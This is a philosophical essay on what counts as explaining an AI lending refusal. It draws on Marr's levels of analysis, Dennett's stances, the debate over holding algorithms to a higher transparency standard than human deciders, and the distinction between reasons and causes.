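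Rebera and colleagues invent three cases about hiring and lending. In the hiring case, a multinational summarily rejects a highly qualified applicant. Its staff tell him that an AI system made the decision from a massive number of weighted data points, but no one can tell him which ones. He expected a good reason but gets no reason at all, so he can't tell whether there was a good one.

In another case, a bank refuses a loan to a small-business owner and emails her an "AI Decision Report", a huge data file that she does not know how to open. At a meeting, the bank's IT team shows her many features the model evaluated, with some of its weightings and thresholds. The team cannot tell her precisely how particular aspects of her application affected the result, and she leaves without a clear idea of why the bank turned her down.

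In the remaining case, the bank also refuses the loan, but a manager invites the owner in, explains the decision using the details of her application, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She may still think the bank's criteria are wrong or even unfair, but she can probably make sense of what happened, partly because the manager has treated her as someone who matters.

Better explanations could prevent much of the harm in the cases of hiring and the unreadable report, and Rebera and colleagues recommend contrastive and counterfactual ones. But they think the risk would remain even without any opacity, because people have expectations about how others should treat them as well as what they should be told. Someone may understand exactly why a machine decided against them and still feel that no machine should have made that decision. A clear explanation given without respect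 may also fail. A bank could keep a manager for these conversations, but would lose some of the independence that made the system attractive.

The argument relies on invented scenarios, not on data about how often such harm occurs. A perfect readout of Ana's features plausibly would not console her, but the bank manager can explain the decision only if somebody knows what counted against the applicant. In a bank that used an opaque network, mechanistic interpretability might make that conversation with the applicant possible. A current language model could also conduct much of the conversation, so the most important doubt may be one that Rebera and colleagues mention briefly, that the machine's respect would be insincere.

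Comfort is also a poor test of an explanation. Rebera and colleagues accept that a coherent but untrue account can help a person make sense of an event, and they warn that pursuing psychologically satisfying explanations could make manipulation easier. For example, a lender might comfort Ana with a false story about her file.

### Whether context changes what explains

Lewis would object to giving context such a large role. He holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A car crash has countless causes, among them an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the upbringing that made the driver reckless. People who each call a different one "the cause" may agree about the history and disagree only about which part matters for their inquiry. For Lewis, the whole explanation is the whole truth about the causal history, though no one could know or convey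 it.

On this view, what the listener wants affects only how well someone explains. The speaker may give too little information, or information that is false, already known, about the wrong part of the history or too disorganized to follow. Lewis points out that someone describing Melbourne's trains and trams can fail in the same ways, and concludes, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation." If he is right, a complete account of the lender's network explains much about Ana's refusal, whether or not she can use any of it.

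A follower of Lewis can also answer the story of the tower. In the housemaid's account, the Chevalier's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, brought about the tower's height, and he had that wish before he built the tower. If both accounts are true, they describe different parts of one causal history, and the direction of explanation never reverses. This seems a good reply, and it weakens van Fraassen's claim that context helps to settle what explains what.

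Lewis's thesis gives less support to the view that mechanistic transparency would be enough. Complete knowledge of the network covers only part of the causal history of Ana's refusal, which also includes the training data, the choice of 8% and the events that left her with a short file. Lewis also limits his thesis to explaining events, so it does not cover "why should I bear this?", which asks for a justification.

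Lewis accepts that people use "rather than" to ask for particular information. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but citing it would have been a wrong answer, because it would have drawn him to the other places too. If the lender sent Ana a record of every activation, Lewis could say that it explained her refusal badly, and van Fraassen that it didn't answer her question. Either way, somebody would still have to go through the record, compare it with Ben's and tell her about the credit file.

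## Marr's three levels of analysis applied to a decision model

Someone examining the record of Ana's run could list its numbers, describe the steps the network followed, or say what the network was estimating and why that estimate suits a lender. Marr (1982) distinguished these kinds of explanation in *Vision*, a book about how brains and machines see, and researchers now apply his scheme to neural networks.

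### Cash registers and feathers

Marr introduces the levels with a supermarket cash register. The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two groups. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions define addition mathematically, so addition is the right computation.

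The *algorithmic level* covers how a cash register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. Most registers use decimal digits, start with the rightmost and carry. The *implementational level* covers the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure with a pencil instead of wires and transistors.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because a choice at one level usually leaves several options at the others. He also thought neuroscientists had neglected the computational level, and compared studying vision through neurons alone with studying bird flight through feathers alone. People need aerodynamics to make sense of a feather's structure, but he did not think aerodynamics could replace the study of feathers. Someone who knew the wiring of a cell in the eye could explain how it behaves without knowing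 why that behaviour is useful for seeing. The theory of the task would explain why, but many procedures could perform the task, and the theory alone would not show which one the eye follows.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, defend this view and add that findings at one level narrow the search at the others. For example, the available components may rule out some procedures.

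*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the computational level explains something by itself. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, so researchers expected it to do worse when the right answer was unusual, even in tasks where that should not matter. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The researchers predicted this pattern without tracing a circuit, though only a study of the network could show which parts produce the wrong number.

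### Ana's refusal at each level

At the computational level, the network estimates the probability that an applicant will default. This suits the lender because the lender loses money when borrowers default and the items on the application form are related to repayment.

The lender could try to define the right computation by conditions, as Marr did for the cash register. For example, among applicants to whom the network gives a 9% chance of default, about 9 in 100 should default. This condition is not enough, because a network that gave everyone the average default rate would also meet it. If the lender also requires the estimate to use everything on the form, the right answer for Ana is the share of applicants with exactly her details who would default. But the lender still has to decide which details to ask for, what counts as a default and over how many years, so the task is less clearly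 defined than adding up a bill.

At the algorithmic level, an explanation describes the steps that lead from the application to the score. For example, the network might raise the score only when an applicant has both a thin credit record and heavy borrowing, as in the circuit imagined earlier. Another network might produce the same estimates by comparing each application with the most similar past ones.

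The implementational level consists of the particular numbers, such as the weights and activation of the unit worked through earlier. A full account would also cover every other unit and perhaps the chips that did the multiplication.

The 8% rule has its own computational level. Explaining the rule at that level would require showing why a cutoff at 8% suits the lender's purposes.

### The dispute over features and circuits

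Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels features and circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues put circuits and sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features in activations, at the implementational level. They use the algorithmic level for what researchers infer from a model's behaviour, such as its patterns of error.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the weights and the hardware at the implementational level. They point out that researchers already know almost everything about this level because they can read every number. But researchers lack the algorithm, in which features are the variables. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

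Part of the disagreement may arise because one explanation can contain both kinds of information. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)*, a satisfactory mechanistic explanation includes an algorithm and an account of where in the network it runs. For example, "a thin record and heavy borrowing together raise the score" is an algorithmic claim, while "these six units in the third layer compute that effect" is an implementational one. A researcher who reports a circuit usually wants to establish both.

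People can also confuse Marr's levels with differences in size. A circuit is larger than a unit, but Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr was distinguishing kinds of analysis, not wholes from their parts. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience (2024)* treats neurons, circuits and larger modules as more or less abstract descriptions within the implementational level. On this view, an engineer who found a large circuit and showed that disabling it lowered Ana's estimate would still need to explain the steps the circuit carries out.

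Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the boundary between levels. The designer of a cash register can write down a procedure before choosing the parts, but nobody wrote a procedure for the lender's network before training set its weights. Separating the levels is still of some use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* concerns networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Their circuits differed, so researchers had disagreed about whether they solved the problem in the same way, but at a more abstract level they shared one solution. Two lenders' networks could similarly have different circuits but treat Ana alike for the same broad reason.

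Resolving this dispute would change little for Ana. Mechanistic transparency would fully explain both lower levels wherever the boundary lies. It would also show what the network computes, but not why that computation suits the task, because that depends on how borrowers behave.

### Who needs which explanation

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses Marr's levels to decide what kind of explanation different people need. His main example is a system that assesses loan risk. He assigns questions about *what* a system does and *why* to the computational level, *how* to the algorithmic level, and *where* to the implementational level.

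| Role | Example at Ana's lender | Main question | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | What? | Computational |
| Executor | Employee who acts on the estimate | Why? | Computational |
| Decision subject | Ana | Why? | Computational |
| Data subject | Past borrower whose records the lender used in training | Why? | Computational |
| Examiner | Regulator | Why? | Computational |
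| Creator | Engineer | How? Where? | Algorithmic and implementational |

The assignments are flexible. For example, Ana might ask *where* the lender processes her data to find out which country's law protects it.

Zednik takes a "why" question to be about which facts in the world the system's outputs depend on and reflect. Ana should be able to find out that the length of her credit file counted, but she does not need to know how the software encodes it. His argument is partly about ownership, since her personal data belong to her and the data structures belong to the company. He concludes that transparency for people like Ana involves "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and operates, rather than "looking inside" the system.

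Zednik then rates several techniques by the questions they can answer. A *heatmap* highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. It answers "what" questions in detail, and could help a clerk trace a strange estimate to a mistyped date of birth. It also answers "why" questions if people can recognise what it highlights. When a network reads a handwritten 2 and the highlighted pixels form a 2, the heatmap shows that the network is responding to the digit. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs, and a heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. When people can't recognise the highlighted parts, Zednik suggests LIME, which fits a simpler rule around one case, though he warns that it may oversimplify.

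For "how" questions, Zednik considers *feature detectors*, which are units that respond to one recognisable feature and affect the output. Bau and colleagues found units for trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees. Zednik rates this technique highly because engineers can use it to repair a system, but it works only if a few units are responsible for the feature.

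When a network's computation is spread across many units, it can help to use *diagnostic classifiers*, which are second networks trained to read information from the first network's activations. Hupkes and colleagues used them to study how networks work out sums with brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that finishes the inner bracket first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The activations fitted the running total better. Zednik criticizes the technique because researchers must already have candidate procedures in mind, and because it is unclear how they could use the results to change what the network does.

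Zednik is optimistic that such techniques can give each group the explanation it needs. But the techniques he recommends for Ana's question mostly show which inputs mattered, which is not enough for a mechanistic explanation as Barez and colleagues define it. The techniques that identify internal parts mainly serve engineers. If his division is right, mechanistic interpretability would help Ana only indirectly.

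One of Zednik's own examples suggests that the division is too strict. He imagines that the loan system has learned categories resembling character traits, and that it classes an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as "foolhardy" and therefore risky. He says engineers would benefit from discovering this category, but the applicant surely would too. If she were told only that the loss had counted against her, she might assume the lender was worried about her savings. If she knew the network had grouped her with reckless people, she could object that falling victim to fraud is not recklessness.

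### What the computational "why" explains

Marr's research on vision shows what he meant by "why". Each eye receives a slightly different image, and to judge depth the visual system has to match points that come from the same object. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, describe an example with four points in each image, where only four of the 16 possible pairs are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the system gives each point one partner and prefers matches in which the difference between the two images changes smoothly almost everywhere.

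This works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most objects have smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, the same computation would no longer find the correct matches, even if every neuron worked as before. Shagrir and Bechtel conclude that the mechanism can show how the system performs the computation, but not why the computation finds correct matches.

Similarly, if people with short credit files default more often, that explains why giving weight to file length suits the lender's task. It does not explain why the lender chose to estimate default instead of something else, or why Ana should be subject to the result.

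Suppose an insurer used a network to estimate which claimants would give up if it rejected their first claim. A computational explanation could show that the network tracks real differences in how often people appeal, and that its estimates are well suited to saving the insurer money. A claimant who learned this would know why the computation suited the task but would still have good grounds for complaint.

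In his cash register example, Marr takes the conditions on the bill as given and shows that addition satisfies them. He doesn't show that the conditions are fair, which is easy to miss because they concern what things should cost. A shop that charges less per item for ten than for one breaks the condition that paying for the goods in separate piles shouldn't change the total. It therefore needs a different computation, but nothing in Marr's argument implies that its prices are less fair.

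### Whether complete levels would leave a question open

Suppose Ana had a complete explanation at every level. She would know that the network estimates the risk of default, that borrowers with short files have defaulted more often at this lender, and how every weight contributed to her 9.1%. She could still ask whether it is fair to hold a short file against someone who has not had time to build a longer one. Asking this would not mean she had misunderstood the explanation, which covers how well the computation suits its task but not whether it is fair to use it on her.

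The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has a related doubt. He thinks the levels suit specialised processes with well-defined tasks, such as early vision, but cannot provide a general framework that also covers explanations of people by their beliefs, desires and reasoning. In *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, Jurjako (2025) replies that the levels can apply to the mind as a whole and help relate such explanations to processes in the brain. Even if Jurjako is right, relating a bank manager's reasons to the manager's brain would not show that they were good reasons for refusing Ana.

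A defender of Marr can reply that this treats the computational level too narrowly. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* says that a computational explanation should cover why a behaviour occurs in its context. For example, people expect a chatbot to give them true information, which encourages it to develop an ability to recall facts. Shagrir and Bechtel add that scientists often have to study a system's environment to discover its task. For Ana's lender, such an explanation would include its aim of avoiding losses and the applicants' circumstances.

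That would answer some of what she wants to know and might give her a way to challenge the decision. Suppose file length predicts repayment among people who have always lived in the country but not among recent arrivals, many of whom repaid loans abroad for years. For recent arrivals, the computation would not suit the task, just as matching by smoothness would not suit a world of spiky objects. If Ana were a recent arrival, she could object that the lender was failing by its own standard.

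The reply is persuasive, but it gives little support to the idea that mechanistic transparency would be enough. The facts that make this richer explanation useful to Ana come from repayment records and people at the lender. Those facts would not settle every objection either. If short files predicted default equally well for everyone, Ana could no longer say that the lender had misjudged the risk, but she could still say that newcomers should not be disadvantaged for having no local record.

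## Dennett's three stances and the dispute over a double standard

People usually explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and desires. If a bank manager had refused Ana, the explanation might be that the manager thought three years of credit history was too little and wanted to avoid a loss. Some philosophers think this kind of explanation is also enough for a neural network, and that anyone who demands an account of its inner workings is holding it to a standard they don't apply to the manager. Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict and explain what a system does.

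### Playing chess against a computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of each key press through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but be a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something is wrong with it, such as when they predict it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

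From the *design stance*, the player predicts the machine's moves from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. Someone who knew the program could work out the next move from its instructions without using any physics. The parts can be as large as a component that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. These predictions fail if the machine breaks down.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the most rational one, given the rules, the position on the board and the aim of winning. A player who does this takes the *intentional stance*, treating the computer as if it had beliefs about the game, a desire to win and enough rationality to act on them. Such a prediction can fail because of a weakness in the program as well as a breakdown.

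Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs. A player who calls them "Intentional whatnots" instead will predict the same moves. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### Patterns that physics alone would miss

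Dennett denied that the intentional stance is just a shortcut for people who can't do the physics. Replying to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, he considered Martians who can calculate every physical event on Earth and never need to mention beliefs. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he telephones an order for shares. But the broker could have moved his fingers differently, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians did not notice this, Dennett says, they would be missing a pattern that really exists.

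Dennett developed the idea in *Real Patterns* (1991). According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, his test for a real pattern is whether the data can be compressed. For example, one could describe a grid of black and white dots by listing every dot. If the dots form stripes, a much shorter description will do, even if it has to ignore a few misplaced dots or list them as exceptions. Dennett thinks talk of beliefs and desires picks out patterns in behaviour in the same way.

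The lender might refuse thousands of people, each with different activations in its network, and the description "it gives high estimates to people with short files who want to borrow heavily" might cover nearly all of them. Someone who had only the activations could calculate every estimate without noticing this pattern. But mechanistic transparency also includes understanding the features and circuits, which should reveal it. Dennett's argument therefore counts more against a bare numerical record than against mechanistic transparency.

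### Ana's refusal from each stance

Marr's levels are different questions about one system, and a full explanation answers all of them. Dennett's stances are strategies for predicting what a system will do, so a person can pick whichever one works. The design stance also spans two of Marr's levels, because it includes both following a program step by step and tracing signals through properly working transistors.

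The intentional stance resembles Marr's computational level because both start from the system's task. But someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system does its task well, while Marr wanted to show why a computation suits the task. He could do that for a cash register without treating it as if it had beliefs.

From the physical stance, Ana was refused because electrical charges moved in a certain way through the chips of the lender's server. This explanation would matter to her only if a faulty chip had changed a number.

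From the design stance, the network turned her application into an estimate of 9.1%, and a separate rule compared the estimate with 8%. A fuller account would include what each part of the network contributed, such as the circuit imagined earlier for applicants with thin records and high borrowing. Almost everything researchers could learn through mechanistic interpretability belongs to this stance. One complication is that training produced the network's parts, whereas an engineer gave each part of a chess program its function. Researchers therefore have to infer what the network's parts are for from what they do.

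From the intentional stance, the network "believes" that people with short files and large loans often default and that Ana has a short file and a large loan, and it "wants" its estimates to be accurate. It therefore rates her a greater risk than Ben. This explanation is close to what the bank manager would have said.

### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people should ask algorithms for explanations of this last kind. They start from how people justify everyday actions. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. People who ask why she stayed in don't want a description of her neurons, which would obscure the answer. They think that judges and officials justify decisions in the same way, though their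 reasoning involves more beliefs. Even after months of deliberation, people usually explain a decision in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most.

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that human deciders are opaque. People who assess loans rely partly on hunches, and they quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed, well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Yet, as far as they know, nobody has required a human decider to give anything like a design-level explanation. Since organisations use algorithms to do the same work, Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation expected of humans should be enough for algorithms too.

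They do not oppose a legal right to an explanation. They object to proposals like that of a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that some uses of deep neural networks might have to wait until the networks could produce a "full and satisfactory explanation". Such a rule could keep out a better system while human decision-makers were held to a looser standard. They prefer explanations that show how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

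One objection is that an algorithm can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court can too, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever decides. Another objection is that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes. They answer that people need the threat of punishment because, unlike machines, they can have bad motives. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

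The argument works well against the idea that the lender owes Ana a description of its circuits. She would not get a comparable description from a bank manager, and it would not help her much. The argument has less bearing on what a regulator should be able to inspect. People don't ask how a bank manager's brain produced a decision partly because nobody could tell them, and a lender with mechanistic transparency would not have that excuse.

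### How well people think they understand human deciders

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested a similar idea in online experiments, which Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Each participant in the first experiment read about one of three tasks: judging whether a defendant would reoffend, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from video interviews. Some participants read that a human expert would do the task and others that an algorithm would. They then rated how well they understood the process, and for all three tasks, those who read about the human gave higher ratings.

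Another group first had to explain how the human or the algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. Ratings fell for both deciders, but further for the human, and in some cases the gap between them disappeared.

Bonezzi's team ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they told participants that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending, participants felt they understood the human expert better, but their ratings of the algorithm did not change. Participants felt they understood a radiologist less well after thinking about how they differed from the radiologist, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. The team concluded that people assume other humans decide much as they would.

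These results support the suspicion that people overrate their understanding of human experts. They do not show that humans and algorithms are equally opaque, because the experiments measured what people thought they understood, not how much anyone could find out. The team also argues that holding algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people may harm society. Young points out that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, and suggests that clear evidence of accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

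### Faulty sensors and black boxes

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms with two arguments. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Described from the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description omits the fact investigators most needed, that the design allowed a single bad sensor to cause a disaster.

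Design sometimes explains human behaviour too. Some people with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily, and the disorder explains this better than any wish to insult. But scientists often cannot give a design explanation of people's actions, because they know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. Engineers can examine most algorithms more easily and can also change them. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people decide, so algorithms should be held to the higher standard by default. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this default, such as the loss of a valuable but opaque system.

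They also mention, without developing it, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. This seems a good reason to treat the two differently. A regulator could test the lender's network every night, but it would be outrageous to do the same to a loan officer's brain.

In the first argument, they concede that an intentional explanation may be enough when a system works properly. In the second, which they call the argument from proper black boxes, they doubt that a genuine intentional explanation is always available even then. Suppose the network arrived at Ana's 9.1% through hundreds of small interactions between items on her application, and no short list of beliefs would predict its estimates. The lender would then have nothing to report from the intentional stance and could explain the estimate only by describing the network's design.

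The two sides are closer than they seem. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, a later paper he wrote alone, Zerilli accepts that people need design-level explanations to repair malfunctions, and when an intentional explanation does not yet predict a system's behaviour reliably. The aircraft case is mainly about preventing another crash, whereas Ana wants an explanation of a decision about herself. For her, the lesson of the crash is that somebody should be able to check whether a fault produced her estimate.

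### Whether human opacity is safer

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs the argument of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill attacks only the second, arguing that even if people and AI are equally transparent, what is hidden in each may not be equally dangerous.

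Human thought processes evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different purposes. Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers who fear that an AI system could carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however obscure their motives. Hill also gives the example that human racism is fairly predictable, but an algorithm could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

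Hill concludes that there is no double standard. If some people had minds as varied, fast-changing and indifferent to human welfare as AI systems might be, we should not trust them with decisions either.

At Ana's lender, a loan officer might mark down applicants for their accents, and an investigator would know to look for that. A network might mark people down for an unnamed combination of details, and it would apply the same pattern to every applicant. But Hill gives no evidence that human prejudice is uniform enough for the argument to hold, and loan officers' hunches can differ a good deal. The argument also supports giving access to people who can look for hidden patterns, but it does not show that Ana should receive a more detailed explanation than the bank manager's.

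### Explaining a system by its goal

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, propose a different use of the design stance. They think simplified explanations of individual decisions can mislead the public about what a model is like. They want organisations to explain what goal a system serves, how far it achieves that goal, and what evidence supports that measurement. They call this *design publicity*.

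Ana's lender might state publicly that the network is meant to predict default within five years, that about 9 in 100 borrowers with estimates near 9% defaulted, and that independent auditors checked this on loans not used in training. If the lender also aimed to avoid bias against newcomers, it would publish how well it had met that aim. It could do all this without anyone examining the network's internals or even knowing what its features are.

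Loi and colleagues argue that this kind of transparency is easier to connect with justification. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, on which a fair procedure can make its results fair. They hold that if a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree and the organisation uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. On this view, the lender could be justified in refusing Ana even if she would have repaid the loan in full.

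The proposal makes the lender state its goals, which a circuit diagram does not show. But the lender could send the same statement to everyone it refused. Ana would not learn that the length of her file had counted against her, so she could not point out that the credit bureau had missed an older account. The argument also holds only if the goals are justifiable and the lender achieves them well enough. Publishing the goals does not establish either condition, but it does give Ana and others something definite to dispute.

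### A reason or a convenient prediction

Zerilli gives the fullest account of what it would mean to take the intentional stance towards a scoring model. His example is a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its "beliefs" include the facts it is given about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, such as that people over a certain age who committed very serious offences are high-risk. He claims only that these play the same part in predicting the network's output as beliefs play in predicting a person's behaviour, not that the network literally believes them.

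Zerilli thinks such an explanation will often let people assess a decision, because a short list of beliefs can predict much of what the system does. One American risk tool used 137 variables, but researchers found they could predict its results from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions. And if a prisoner learned that a tool associated Hispanic heritage with crime, that would be enough to challenge its decision in court. Someone who already knows what good sentencing or prudent lending requires can use the explanation to judge whether the decision was justified, but Zerilli adds that the explanation does not itself justify the decision.

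Zerilli admits that a scoring network "wants" little more than to produce scores like those it learned from, which is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. He also accepts that a short, accurate explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or desires could be just as useful. This weakens the case for the intentional stance in particular. We can predict Ana's estimate at least as well from "a short file raises the estimate" as from "the network believes that short files mean risk."

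Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that Dennett himself also requires an intentional explanation to provide predictive power that the other stances did not already give. A chess player who assumes that the computer will choose a good move can predict the move without knowing the program. Someone who assumed that the lender's network was a good estimator could predict that Ana's score would be close to the real default rate among people like her, but could not discover the network's peculiarities that way. Zerilli describes a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. The researchers who trained it had deliberately chosen photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Nobody would have predicted the network's reliance on snow by asking what a rational observer of wolves would do. Someone who did not know how the photographs were chosen would have had to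 test the network before saying that it "believed" snow indicated a wolf.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still cite the wrong factor. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both correlated with race. He thinks an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Suppose most of the lender's applicants with short files are young. "The network thinks young people are risky" might then predict its estimates fairly well, even if age had never been one of its inputs. If Ana were 45 and had a short file because she had recently moved to the country, that explanation would be wrong in her case. Mechanistic knowledge could expose the error by showing that her estimate depended on the length of her file.

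A person's reason is also partly a commitment. If a loan officer told Ana that her three-year file was too short and then approved an otherwise identical applicant with a two-year file, Ana could accuse the officer of inconsistency. The officer knows this, and so has a motive to stick to the stated reason. A sentence about the network's "beliefs" does not affect how the network scores the next applicant, although the lender could promise to check that the sentence stays true.

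The intentional stance can therefore help Ana predict and challenge the network's estimates, but using it does not show that the network refused her for a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction model can act for reasons. A reason is easier to attribute to the lender, whose staff wanted to limit losses and believed the network's estimates. But the lender's reason for refusing Ana was that her estimate was above 8%, and under its rule it would have refused her whatever had pushed the estimate that high.

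## Reasons, causes and the argument that no mechanism can justify a decision

The lender refused Ana because her estimate was above 8%. That "because" could introduce a cause of the refusal, the lender's reason for it or an attempt to justify it. Some philosophers think an account of a mechanism deals only with causes, so it could never justify a decision. Their argument is easier to assess with an understanding of how reasons relate to causes, which philosophers have disputed since the 1950s.

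### John gives blood

A *motivating reason* is a consideration that someone acted on. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A cause, such as the loan officer's tiredness in the earlier example, need not be a consideration.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example in which these differ. John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. He could ask his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered.

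The van's visit is one cause of John's donation. His motivating reason is that giving blood is an easy way to find out whether he is ill. He also has a strong normative reason not to donate, since his blood could put other people at risk and a doctor's test would not. Babic and colleagues conclude that he should probably have gone to his doctor. Someone could therefore know exactly why John gave blood and still think he was wrong to do it.

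The same consideration can move someone to act and be a good reason for the act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). If John had been healthy and had given blood because hospitals were short of it, the shortage would have been both what moved him and a good reason to donate.

### Whether the reason someone acts on is a cause

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a why-question, but it gives only a cause. Anscombe called such causes *mental causes* and held that "a motive is not a cause at all".

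In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh explains that, for Anscombe, a motive *interprets* an action by showing why it made sense from the agent's point of view. A man who kills in revenge for his brother's death sees that death as a harm and his own act as harming someone in return. Anscombe thought that these ideas of good and harm distinguish revenge from a mental cause such as being startled. But she accepted that the line is not always sharp, and gave "I put it down because he told me to" as an unclear case.

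A. I. Melden argued similarly in 1961 that stating a motive describes the action more fully. When a driver raises an arm to signal a turn, "to signal" describes what the driver is doing, not an earlier event that caused the arm to move.

Donald Davidson defended the opposite view in a 1963 paper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he started from the fact that a person can have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who vacuums early in the morning may have two reasons in mind, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act only on the first. Davidson thought that the reason a person acts on must be the one that causes the action, because nothing else could distinguish it from the others.

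Davidson also had to answer the logical connection argument, which *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) lists among the traditional objections to causal theories. According to this argument, a desire to signal can't cause signalling, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and we can't describe the desire without mentioning signalling. Davidson replied that this is a fact about descriptions. "The spark that started the fire" describes a spark by its effect, but the spark still caused the fire.

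Davidson's own theory has trouble with *deviant causal chains*. Suppose a loan officer wants to refuse Ana, and the thought makes his hand shake so badly that he presses the "refuse" button by accident. His desire caused the refusal, but he did not refuse her for a reason. Davidson therefore needs the desire to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have struggled to say what the right way is. Most of them still accept some version of his theory.

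Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason must show what seemed worth doing from the agent's point of view. According to Singh, the remaining dispute is whether such an explanation is a special type of causal explanation, as Davidson thought, or a different kind altogether.

Wilfrid Sellars made a related point about knowledge in 1956. A thermometer responds reliably to temperature. Sellars thought that people who know something is green also respond reliably, but they recognise that their reports are reliable and can defend them. On his view, calling a person's state knowledge places it in what he called the space of reasons, among the things people justify and use to justify others, as well as describing it.

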